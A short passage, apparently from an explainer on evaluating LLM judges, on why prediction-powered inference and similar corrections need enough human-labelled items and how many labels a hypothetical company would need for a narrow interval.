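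Neither correction can make up for a very small sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15 labelled items, because prediction-powered inference can do worse than using the human labels alone when there are very few of them. The company in this example would have to label about 750 pairs to narrow its interval to 3 points either way.
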